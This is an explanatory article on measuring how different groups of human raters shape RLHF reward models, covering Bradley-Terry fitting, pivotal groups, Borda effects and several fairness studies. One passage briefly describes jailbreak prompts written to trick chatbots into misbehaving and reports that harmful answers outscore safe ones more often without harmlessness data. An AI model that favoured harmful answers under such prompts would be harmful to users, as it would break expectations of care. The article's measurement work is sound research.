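# Measuring how much each group of raters shapes a reward model

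## What is a reward model, and why ask which raters shaped it?

A reward model takes a prompt and an AI system's answer and returns a numerical score for the answer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a language model that only continues text into an assistant whose answers people like. Paying people to grade every answer the language model produces in training would be too expensive, so a limited group of raters judges a sample. The reward model learns to predict their judgements, and its scores are then used in place of human judgement.

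*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the usual pipeline in three stages. First, developers fine-tune a language model on curated prompts and responses. Next, raters compare answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and developers train the reward model on those picks. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards high scores, with a penalty that keeps it close to the fine-tuned version.

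Raters' choices can affect models outside the project that paid for them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, uses an existing open reward model and collects no new human labels. The preferences that went into that reward model therefore also shape a second system.

Those preferences may come from very few people. According to a table of early RLHF studies in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 28 people, all under 55, gave more than 80% of the feedback in the work of Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, and Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used 40 raters. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' ratings. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for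 low-income students, so training steers the chatbot away from the subject. The poorer students lose much more from this than the majority gains. The company would want to know whose ratings caused the change, and whether the chatbot would bring up the grant more often without them.

### From comparisons to scores

Write x for a prompt, A and B for two answers to it, and r(x, A) for the score that the reward model gives to A. Most preference tuning, according to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns two scores into a probability:

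P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its input here is the score gap, A's score minus B's. A gap of 0 gives A an even chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Because only the gap matters, adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction, and a score of 4 is good or bad only relative to other scores.

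Training means choosing the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, so that the answers raters chose tend to come out ahead. With N comparisons, and with c_i for the chosen and d_i for the rejected answer in comparison i on prompt x_i, developers minimise the loss

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r_θ(x_i, c_i) − r_θ(x_i, d_i)),

where the sum runs over all N comparisons and log is the natural logarithm. A comparison in which the chosen answer leads by 3 adds about 0.05 to the sum. One in which it trails by 3 adds about 3.05.

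It helps to work through the smallest possible case. Suppose n raters compare the same two answers, k of them choose A, and nothing restricts the gap g between the two scores. In particular there is no regularisation, the extra penalty developers often add to keep scores or parameters small. The total loss is

−k log σ(g) − (n − k) log(1 − σ(g)).

Its slope with respect to g is nσ(g) − k, so the loss reaches its minimum where σ(g) = k/n. Solving for g gives

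g = log(k / (n − k)).

The fitted gap between the rewards for A and B is the log-odds of the pooled vote, which is the logarithm of the ratio of votes for A to votes for B. If 70 raters out of 100 choose A, the gap is log(70/30), or about 0.85. An even split gives a gap of zero. If the raters are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the gap has no finite best value and only regularisation or stopping training early limits it. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, state that any reward that fits the pooled preferences exactly must have a gap equal to the pooled log-odds on every pair.

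### The loss has no column for the rater

That calculation used only n and k. Suppose 100 raters, 50 younger and 50 older, vote 60 to 40 for A. Both groups might have split 30 to 20 for A, or all 50 younger raters might have chosen A while the older raters voted 40 to 10 for B. The loss and the fitted gap, about 0.41, are the same in both cases, so the finished scores for this pair can't show which split occurred. But removing the younger raters leaves the gap unchanged in the first case and lowers it to −1.39 in the second, which puts B well ahead.

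The full loss also leaves out the rater's identity. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, write a training example in the standard form, as a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one, with no record of who chose it. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects the choices but the reward model never receives it as an input.

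One defence of this practice treats disagreement as noise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes a view in which each answer has one true utility and raters differ from it only by random bias, which averages out with more data. That works if the biases centre on zero. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who worry about tired or distressed raters, point out that collecting more labels doesn't remove a persistent shift in one direction. Their worry is still a hypothesis, but the same arithmetic applies to a lasting difference in values between groups.

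A trained reward model can still carry faint traces of its raters. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same model on 25 different subsets of each of two public datasets, holding out whole raters at a time. They then checked how the model's predictions for a comparison changed when it was left out of the training data. In one dataset, predictions got much worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. The researchers conclude that the models had memorised this trait through the raters' prompts and preferences, though it was never an input. Finding this took 25 training runs and data on the raters' demographics, and the result shows how well the models predict this group's choices, not how much the group changed anyone else's rankings.

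### Ratings on one prompt move scores on another

The single-pair formula also assumes that several raters vote on the same pair, but *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that each prompt has exactly one rater in two of the best-known public datasets. Pooling happens inside the model instead, because a single language model with a small added output layer scores every answer to every prompt, and each comparison adjusts parameters that all the scores share.

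*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a toy example in which three answers have one feature, with values 0, 1 and 2, and each answer's score is that feature times a single parameter. Three items have six possible strict orders, but this model can produce only two of them, rising or falling with the feature. Votes between the first and second answers therefore also determine the order of the second and third, even if nobody compared those two. If the feature is length and the answers belong to different prompts, a group that rated only recipes and preferred long ones would also make the model score long answers above short ones on questions about grief.

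The effect can be strong enough to override a unanimous preference. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that when scores are linear in fixed features, fitting them with the Bradley-Terry loss (or any of a broad class of convex losses) can rank B above A even though every rater put A above B, because votes on other pairs pull the shared parameters that way. This is an existence proof about a simplified model, and real reward models usually adjust their features during training too, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. A milder effect does appear in practice. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models relied on simple cues such as length and compliance when scoring comparisons they had not seen. Such cues can carry one group's taste on one topic over to another topic.

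Votes on one pair of answers can affect the ranking of another pair even when the answers' scores share no parameters. Dong and colleagues describe three answers in a loop, where the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each by two votes to one. Matching each vote would require a score gap of log 2, but the gaps around a loop must add up to zero, so no set of scores can match all three. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when comparisons cover all pairs evenly and the scores are otherwise free, the fitted scores rank answers by their average chance of beating the alternatives, a voting rule known as the Borda count. A group's votes on A against C can therefore help decide whether A outranks B.

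### Why a group's share of the data misleads

The obvious way to gauge a group's weight is to count its comparisons. Even for one pair of answers this goes wrong. Let s be the group's share of the votes on the pair, p the fraction of the group that chose A, and q the fraction of everyone else that did. Then

pooled vote for A − pooled vote without the group = s(p − q).

If a group votes like everyone else, p = q and the group has no effect on the reward model, whatever its size. Here is an invented example with 1,000 votes on one pair.

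| Group | Votes | For A | For B | Fitted score gap without the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 600 | 300 | 300 | 0.46 |
| Second | 250 | 110 | 140 | 0.32 |
| Third | 150 | 135 | 15 | −0.07 |
| All three | 1,000 | 545 | 455 | 0.18 with nobody removed |

Removing the third group, which supplies 15% of the votes, puts B in first place, while removing the first group, which supplies 60%, leaves A there. The third group has this effect partly because its members vote almost unanimously and partly because no other group favors A as strongly. If the second group had voted 225 to 25 for A, removing the third group would leave A comfortably ahead, even though the third group's own votes were the same.

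Across a whole dataset, a group's influence also depends on which prompts it rated. A group with 5% of all comparisons might supply every comparison about religious practice, or it might spend its 5% on questions where thousands of others agree with it. In the second case its votes are mostly redundant, because under the loss, each comparison's pull on the score gap is proportional to 1 − σ(gap), the probability the model gives to the opposite choice. That probability is about 0.05 when the chosen answer already leads by 3 and about 0.95 when it trails by 3.

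The standard loss weights every comparison equally, so one rater who makes 200 comparisons has as much weight as ten who make 20 each. A group's share of the comparisons can therefore differ a good deal from its share of the raters. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, avoid favoring raters who make more comparisons, by dividing each rater's contribution by the number of comparisons that rater made.

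### Four audits and the data they need

Because counting is not enough, an auditor has to measure a group's effect on the model itself, and there are four main ways to try. The auditor can delete the group's comparisons, retrain the reward model and see which score gaps change. Influence functions, which Min and colleagues adapted to reward models, estimate the result of such a deletion from the trained model's derivatives, without retraining. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is a group's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the groups could join the training data. A reweighting audit keeps all the comparisons but refits the model with some groups' comparisons counted more or less, much as Sana and colleagues weight raters to match the American population.

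All four require a record of who made each comparison, which the loss does not use. Sana and colleagues label each comparison with the index of the rater who made it and link that index to the rater's attributes, such as age, education and religion. Without that link, an auditor can still remove or reweight single comparisons but cannot group them by those attributes.

Such data are scarce. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that the RLHF datasets open to analysis typically include prompts, answers and labels, and often timestamps, but do not reliably include rater identifiers. Zhang and colleagues compare three open datasets: HH (released by Anthropic in 2022), PRISM, and their own Community Alignment.

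| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons separable by rater | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

HH had 115 raters, and the 28 mentioned earlier are only those who did most of the work. Min and colleagues used HH for their main experiments, and no one can audit it by group from the public files.

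PRISM is the natural dataset to start with because it links detailed personal profiles to each participant's choices, which *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, says few datasets do. *PEBS* (2026) fitted a pooled reward model to 26,876 of PRISM's comparisons, from 1,391 people with complete demographic records. For raters it never trained on, that model picks the preferred answer 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) notes that over 65% of PRISM's participants are white and over 40% come from the United States and Britain. Many of the subgroups an auditor might care about are therefore small. A subgroup of ten raters, each with the median number of comparisons, would supply about 190 comparisons out of 27,172.

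## What would it mean for a group of raters to decide a ranking?

An auditor has to decide what would count as an answer before asking what 190 comparisons did to a reward model, because people say a group "shaped" or "decided" the model in several different cases. The group might get the rankings it wants because it supplied the votes behind them, or because enough other people wanted the same thing. It might shift thousands of score gaps a little without changing any ranking, or barely shift one gap and change which answer comes first.

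### Three groups and one close vote

Here is an invented example. Raters in three groups compare the same two answers, A and B, and make 1,000 comparisons in all.

| Group | Comparisons | For A | For B | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 350 | 150 | 70% |
| 2 | 300 | 120 | 180 | 40% |
| 3 | 200 | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 510 | 490 | 51% |

The log-odds formula for a single pair gives a fitted score gap of log(510/490), or 0.040, so A comes first. Two of the three groups prefer B, but the scores don't show this. The model gives A only a 51% chance of winning a comparison, but a system that always returns the higher-scoring answer will return A every time.

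Group 1 got the result it wanted, increased the gap, and is the only group whose removal would put B first. It therefore decided this pair's ranking in every sense of "decide", so we need other cases to tell the senses apart.

### Four meanings of "decide"

For each pair on the auditor's test list, Δ is the score gap when the model trains on everyone's comparisons, and Δ₋g is the gap when it trains without group g's.

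| Term | Definition | Needs Δ₋g? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The share of test pairs on which the model puts first the answer that most of the group prefers | No |
| Average influence | The average size of Δ − Δ₋g over the test pairs, ignoring its sign | Yes |
| Pivotal group | Δ and Δ₋g have opposite signs on a given pair | Yes |
| Dominance | The model agrees with the group on every test pair where the groups' majorities differ | No |

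A reward model can have high, nearly equal agreement with two groups of raters even when it matches the larger group every time they disagree. If the groups prefer the same answer on 95 of 100 pairs, and the model's ranking matches the larger group's on all 100, it still agrees with the smaller group on 95% of pairs.

A group's average influence also doesn't determine whether it is pivotal. Suppose A leads B by 505 votes to 495, and a group of 20 voted 16 to 4 for A. Without the group, B leads 491 to 489, so the group is pivotal even though it moved the log-odds gap by only 0.024. On another pair, A leads 900 to 100, and one group cast 300 of A's votes. Removing that group cuts the gap from 2.20 to 1.79, a change about 17 times as large, but A still leads 600 to 100.

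A group can be pivotal for one pair of answers without deciding the others. Suppose the three groups in the main example also compare two other answers, E and F, and E gets 55% of group 1's votes but only 30% in each of the other groups. F wins by 575 votes to 425, even though group 1 preferred E and supplied half the comparisons. We can therefore infer little about the rest of the model from the fact that group 1 is pivotal on A against B.

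A dominant group need not be pivotal either. For example, two groups of 400 might always vote alike, 80% for one answer, while a third group of 200 votes 80% for the other. The two large groups then win every dispute by 680 to 320. If the auditor removes one of them, the answer preferred by the other still wins by 360 to 240, so neither dominant group is pivotal on any pair.

### What pooling does when raters disagree

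With only two answers, a group can't be pivotal for a ranking that most of its members oppose. The pooled share of votes for A is a weighted average of the group's share and everyone else's, so if the pooled share is above one half and everyone else's is below one half, the group's share must be above one half. This rule no longer holds with a third answer, because of how a Bradley-Terry fit combines votes on different pairs.

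Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when each answer's score can vary freely and pairs are covered evenly, the fitted scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of voting theory applied to AI training. They set the slope of the loss to zero for each answer's score. At that point, an answer's average predicted chance of beating the alternatives equals the average share of votes it won against them. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the order by score must match the order by average vote share, which is the Borda order. According to Halpern and colleagues, Zermelo found this equality long before RLHF, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it.

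Suppose 100 raters each compare all three pairs among answers A, B and C, and 25 of them form the group being audited.

| Order of preference | Raters in the group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A, then C | 15 | 39 |
| A, then B, then C | 0 | 36 |
| A, then C, then B | 10 | 0 |

B beats A by 54 to 46 in the direct vote, but A wins all 100 votes against C and B wins only 90. A therefore wins 146 of its 200 comparisons and B wins 144, so the model ranks A first even though most raters prefer B. Without the group, A wins 111 comparisons and B wins 114, so B comes first. (Nobody then prefers C to anything, so the fit needs some regularisation to keep C's score finite.) The group is therefore pivotal for putting A above B, although 15 of its 25 members prefer B. The ten members who put B last caused this, partly through their votes on C. An auditor who looked only at the group's votes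 on A against B would get the direction of its effect wrong.

The Borda count tends to favor answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects instead replace the votes on each pair with a single majority label before fitting. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, B beats both A and C, so it comes first with or without the 25 people who were pivotal under the Borda count.

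Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, argue that measuring how decisive a voter is requires both the voting rule and a description of how people vote. For a reward model, the training procedure is the rule, and the dataset shows how the raters voted. A finding that a group is decisive therefore applies to one dataset and one procedure, and may not hold if either changes.

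The procedure includes the model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes for each answer and turns into a score. Dong and colleagues describe a loop of three answers that can be told apart by two yes-or-no features. If the model uses only the first feature, it can't distinguish the first answer from the third and must score them equally, even though two thirds of the pooled votes favor the third. No group could be pivotal on that pair, however its members voted. Adding the second feature separates the two answers, but the model then has to fit the votes on the whole loop.

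Dong and colleagues generalize this result by comparing a reward model's loss with that of a model that matches every pooled vote share exactly. The excess loss has two parts. One is the information lost when the representation treats different answers as the same. The other, called the agreement cost, is the misfit that remains because a single score per answer can't reproduce the pooled preferences. It doesn't measure agreement with any group. They prove lower bounds on the two parts that move in opposite directions as the representation gets richer. In their experiments on synthetic votes, joke ratings and sushi rankings, richer representations reduced the information loss but raised the agreement cost, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of richness. Those experiments fitted one score to each cluster of similar items, a much simpler setup than a full-sized reward model,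 but they give an auditor reason to expect that two models trained on the same comparisons could have different pivotal groups.

### Measuring agreement: Elle's seven reward models

Agreement is the easiest of the four to measure, since it requires only a finished model and some people's opinions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measured it for seven open reward models. The opinions came from PRISM and from OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans, with answers from 60 demographic groups.

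Elle had each model score every possible answer to each question separately. A softmax turned the scores into shares that add up to 1, with each answer's share proportional to e raised to its score. Elle compared these shares with the fraction of a group that chose each answer. For each question, Elle divided the distance between the two distributions by the largest possible distance and subtracted the result from 1. The agreement figure is the average of these values over all questions, so 1 is a perfect match.

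The models' agreement with PRISM's respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for Pythia7B, and the choice of model affected agreement more than the choice of group did. But the models ranked the groups in a similar order by how closely they agreed with them. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between two models' orderings was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The models agreed most with people from the American South with less formal education.

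The consistency varies more between attributes than that average suggests. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for US citizenship. Citizenship has only two groups, so a correlation of 0.05 across seven models means that five models ordered the groups one way and two the other. On PRISM, the correlations for individual attributes ranged from 0.08 to 0.66.

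Elle's figure also differs from agreement on rankings. Suppose a question has two answers and the model's shares are 55% and 45%. A group that splits 50 to 50 gets an agreement of 0.95, while a group that splits 90 to 10 in the same direction as the model gets 0.65, even though the model puts that group's favorite answer first. Groups with divided opinions will therefore tend to have high agreement with any model whose scores lie close together. This might partly explain why Elle found that groups with more extreme political ideologies ranked lower. Doubling every score would also change the agreement figures without changing any rankings.

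The design does not test whether the matching groups caused the match. The people whose opinions Elle used answered surveys or took part in PRISM, and Elle did not link them to the raters behind the seven models. Three of the models come from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that grew out of the English-speaking open-source machine learning community. According to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), 89.1% of its annotators identified as male and their median age was 26. They seem unlikely to have been mostly Southerners with little schooling.

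Starling, another of the seven, is an even clearer case because it was trained on preferences from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, according to its documentation (Zhu, Frick and colleagues, *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*). Its agreement with PRISM respondents was 0.893, the second highest of the seven. The dataset contains no human raters' comparisons to remove, so no human group can have directly influenced Starling through it. People's ratings may have had an indirect effect, through the training of GPT-4 or of the language model that Starling started from. UltraRM came third, at 0.887, and its developers mixed AI feedback with other open datasets (*UltraFeedback*, 2023). Agreement can also come from the underlying language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models built on different language models differed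 in their values even with identical preference data.

The political theorist Brian Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you do try (*power and luck*, 2012). The distinction also applies to rater groups. Suppose a model agrees with a group on 80% of test pairs, and a model trained without the group agrees with it on 77%. Then 77 points are luck and 3 are decisiveness. Elle's study measures only the first kind of agreement, so it can't separate luck from decisiveness. Dominance has the same weakness, because the model could agree with a group in every dispute even if that group contributed no comparisons.

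### Choosing what to track

An auditor who has trained one model with the group and one without it still has to choose what to compare. The score gap is the most sensitive choice because it shows changes too small to flip a ranking. Such changes can matter in the next stage of training. Under the standard RLHF objective, ideal training multiplies the language model's odds of writing A instead of B by e^(β × gap), where β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. In the three-group example, the gap is 0.040, so A's odds rise by 4% with β at 1, by 49% with β at 10, and about 55-fold with β at 100. For this reason, Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can become large later. However, gaps depend on the scale of the scores. If training on less data shrinks every score by a tenth, the gaps also shrink by a tenth, even though the rankings stay the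 same.

Counting the share of held-out pairs that flip avoids the problem of scale, because it measures only how often the group changes which answer comes first. A reversal from 0.01 to −0.01 counts the same as one from 3 to −3. The result depends heavily on the choice of test pairs, because near-ties flip easily. Almost any group will seem influential if most of the pairs are as close as A and B, but no group will if every pair sets a good answer against gibberish.

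Accuracy on each group's own comparisons shows which groups gain or lose from a ranking. While A leads, the model picks the preferred answer in 70% of group 1's comparisons, 40% of group 2's and 20% of group 3's, or 51% overall. If B led instead, the figures would be 30%, 60% and 80%, or 49% overall. The flip would lower overall accuracy by two points but raise group 3's by 60. However, as long as A leads, accuracy is the same for every group whether the gap is 0.040 or 4.

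Some systems generate several answers and return the one with the highest score. For these systems, the auditor can track which answer is chosen from a fixed set. Eight answers form 28 pairs, 21 of which are among the seven lower-ranked answers. Flips within those 21 pairs don't change what the user sees, but a single flip between the top two answers does.

An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how far two measures can diverge. In the HH dataset, raters judged about half the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the rest by which was less harmful. The two halves differ by instruction rather than by demographic group, but combining them mixes conflicting preferences in the same way. The researchers trained one reward model on all the data and one on each half. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons and how often it scored a harmful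 answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

Leaving out the harmlessness comparisons raised helpfulness accuracy from 68.2% to 72.6%, but the harmful answer then won on 52.4% of jailbreak prompts, up from 25.1%. Halving the training data may account for some of each change. Even so, an auditor who tracked only helpfulness accuracy would report that the harmlessness comparisons were slightly damaging, and would miss that the harmful answer wins about twice as often without them.

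## Do ratings from different groups produce different models?

A group whose ratings match everyone else's has no effect on a reward model, so it makes sense to check whether different groups' ratings produce different models before auditing a pooled one. The most direct way is to train one model per group and compare the results.

### One model per group

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, did this with 1,095 people from the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers. All the prompts were about gender. The answers came from a language model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as someone else, such as a Republican voter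 or a believer in patriarchy. In about 85% of cases, people who rated the same answer gave it different ratings.

Some of the disagreement followed group lines. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. For emotional awareness, conservatives' odds of a higher rating were 27% above liberals', and Black raters' odds were 44% above White raters'. (The paper sometimes words these as answers being rated "18% less toxic" and so on, but they are ratios of odds.)

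The researchers then built a separate training set from each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings for the two groups in each contrast, so that a difference between the models couldn't come from one group having supplied more data. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each set. The method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. Its loss has the same logistic form as the reward model's, but the score of an answer y to a prompt x is

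s(x, y) = log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x),

where π is the probability that the language model in training gives to the answer and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. An answer's score therefore rises as training makes the model more likely to write it.

Finally, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored what the fine-tuned models wrote. It gave each answer a toxicity score between 0 and 1 and marked it as emotionally aware (1) or not (0). These are the differences, pooled over the seven models:

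| Contrast | Quality | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | 0.046 | 0.001 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

In the first row, about five more answers in every hundred counted as emotionally aware when the training ratings came from liberals. Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised the score by 0.083 over the untuned models, so the gaps in the first two rows are more than half as large as the benefit of training. The gender gap is smaller relative to the effect of training. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by about 0.24, roughly seven times the difference between the women's and men's models.

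Black and conservative raters saw more emotional awareness in the answers, yet the table shows less of it in the models that learned from their ratings. This can happen because DPO learns from pairs in which one answer got a better rating than the other. If a group rates every answer one point higher, the order within each pair stays the same and the training data barely change, so the average ratings don't predict how the models will differ. One possible explanation for the reversal, which the study did not test, is that generous raters leave fewer clear differences between answers for the model to learn from.

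Ali and colleagues also checked whether each difference between groups carried over to the other quality, and found no significant effect. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from those trained on men's (p = 0.86), nor did the liberal and White emotional-awareness models differ significantly in toxicity from their counterparts (p = 0.50 and 0.88). The two qualities are still connected, since training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as training on emotional awareness itself. But if the differences between groups carried over at all, the effect was too small for the study to detect. An auditor who measured only emotional awareness would therefore have missed the difference between training on men's and women's toxicity ratings.

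The way the researchers combined the ratings had a larger effect than gender did. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when they kept every rating, including conflicting ones, and by 0.158 when they replaced each answer's ratings with the most common one. That difference of 0.084, from the same pool of raters, is more than twice the gender gap.

One reason for caution about the group differences is that GPT-4o-mini scored the responses. Two human experts checked 50 of them and agreed with its scores 85% of the time, which is decent but leaves room for error when the effects are three to five points. Errors unrelated to the groups would mostly make the differences harder to detect. But if GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness more as White liberals would, it could make the models trained on their ratings look better than they are. The models would still differ, since the same scorer judged all of them,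 but we couldn't say which was more emotionally aware.

Raters within each group also disagreed with each other a good deal. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. "The conservative model" is thus an average over differing views, and a different sample of conservatives might have produced a somewhat different model.

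The p-values do little to show whether the result depends on which raters were sampled. All seven language models in a contrast learned from the same two samples of raters, so their agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend on the choice of language model. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen with new raters. The study had 138 Black participants, who rated five answers each, so their training set had at most 690 ratings of any one quality and covered fewer than half of the answers. Some of the difference between the White and Black models could come from which answers each sample happened to rate. Training two models on random samples from the same group and measuring how much they differ would be a helpful control, but the study didn't include one.

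Finally, these are fine-tuned language models, not reward models. The DPO score plays the same role as a reward, but the researchers measured what the models wrote, not which of two given answers they scored higher. Models trained on different groups' ratings might differ more or less in the gap between two answers' scores than in the text they write.

### When one group picks the chatbot

The idea that results depend on who does the rating predates this experiment. In late 2023, the 1,500 participants in PRISM talked with 21 chatbots about subjects they chose and rated the answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports how the ranking of the chatbots changed when the researchers counted only some participants' ratings.

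The researchers ranked the chatbots using a random walk, which is more likely to step to a chatbot the more often it beat the current one in pairwise contests. A chatbot's score is the share of time the walk spends on it. The ranking used 6,669 conversations from 1,246 participants, balanced between open-ended chats, chats about personal values and chats about controversial subjects. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's palm-2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States, llama-7b seven places lower in Asia, and mistral-7b seven places higher in Africa.

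These moves, including one of seven places out of 21, are the largest in each region, and PRISM's regional samples are small, with only 114 participants in Africa and 57 in Asia. The researchers found that rankings based on random samples of 100 people were very noisy, with the top position spread fairly evenly among the best ten chatbots, so some of the regional movement is probably chance. Some may also reflect what people talked about. The same analysis found that zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects but not in open-ended chats, and the balancing evens out the three types of conversation but not the topics within them.

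A second experiment in the same paper measured who gains and who loses when one group chooses for everybody. The researchers repeatedly drew a small panel from PRISM's American or British sample and picked the chatbot that the panel rated highest on average. They then assigned that chatbot to a whole population and calculated how highly the people in that population had rated it. Some panels were representative samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over.

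Smaller panels were more likely to choose a chatbot that the population liked less. Panels of American men also did worse for the American population than representative panels of the same size. Whatever minimum level of satisfaction is set, the men's panels were at least as likely to fall short of it. White panels appeared to do better than representative panels for the population as a whole, but worse for people who were not white. Anyone comparing only the overall averages would have chosen the white panels and missed the loss to the minority.

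Even the most popular chatbot was American participants' first choice only 45% of the time when they compared up to four answers, so no panel could have pleased everyone. This limits how much better a more representative panel can do when everybody has to use the same system.

PRISM's chatbots are now several generations old, so their rankings are of historical interest. The experiments also involve choosing among 21 finished chatbots, and no one trained a model on the panel's ratings. A reward model is more flexible than such a choice because it can score one style of answer higher on medical questions and another higher on political ones. It might serve several groups at once, which a single choice of chatbot cannot do, or it might learn one group's preferences in much finer detail.

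### Reward models fit some groups better than others

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) examined reward models directly, testing nine existing ones on PRISM. For each pair of answers that a participant had rated, they checked whether the model put the same answer first. Like Elle's study, this measures agreement with people who did not train the models, but it uses rankings instead of distributions of opinion. For each attribute, they then subtracted the lowest group's agreement from the highest group's.

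| Attribute | Smallest gap among the nine models | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 points | 5.6 points |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 points | 8.4 points |
| Location | 2.7 points | 8.1 points |
| Religion | 7.8 points | 16.1 points |

The religion gaps are the largest and the least reliable. PRISM has 711 non-religious participants but only six who follow folk religions, five Hindus and three Sikhs. An agreement rate of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points with 100 independent comparisons, and comparisons from three people are far from independent, so the error is larger. Measuring the gap between the highest and lowest of ten groups exaggerates it further, because chance helps determine which groups are at the extremes. One of the nine models had a religion gap of 10.1 points that was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). The gaps for ethnicity and location are based on more people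 and were significant for nearly all the models, although the test treats comparisons by the same person as independent, which overstates the certainty of the results.

Two of the nine reward models, RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B, start from the same language model but were trained on different mixtures of preference datasets. The location gap is 8.1 points for RM-Mistral-7B and 5.1 for Eurus-RM-7B. The preference data seem to affect who gets a good fit, but the two mixtures differ in their prompts, answers and sources of feedback, as well as in their raters.

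Li and colleagues also tried to find out which groups' views the models favor. They had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group, and compared the average reward for these answers. White personas averaged −5.47, Black personas −5.79 and Indigenous personas −6.33. Personas from the United States averaged −5.30, and those from Latin America and the Caribbean −6.10. The researchers suggest that people in richer regions use chatbots more and so contribute more preference data. That could be true, but the experiment can't confirm it, because it measures how the reward model scores GPT-4o's impression of each group. If GPT-4o writes a vaguer or more stereotyped answer when it plays an Indigenous person, a reward model could give it a lower score for that reason alone.

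Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) simulate users in *PAFO*, so each group's preferences are known exactly. This makes it easier to see how a majority can dominate the fit. In DSP, one of their two datasets, 500 simulated users each prefer one of five styles of answer. Academic style is the favorite of 60% of users, business style of 25%, and each of the other three styles of 5%. Every comparison sets the user's favorite style against one of the other four, picked at random.

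A standard reward model trained on everyone's comparisons picked the preferred answer 79% of the time for users in the two larger groups, but only 31% of the time for the rest. Simple arithmetic explains why the second figure is worse than guessing. Suppose a model always ranks academic answers first and business answers second, and scores the other three styles equally. For a user who prefers literary answers, the model is wrong whenever the alternative is academic or business, which is half of the comparisons. It is right half the time on the others, so its accuracy is 25%.

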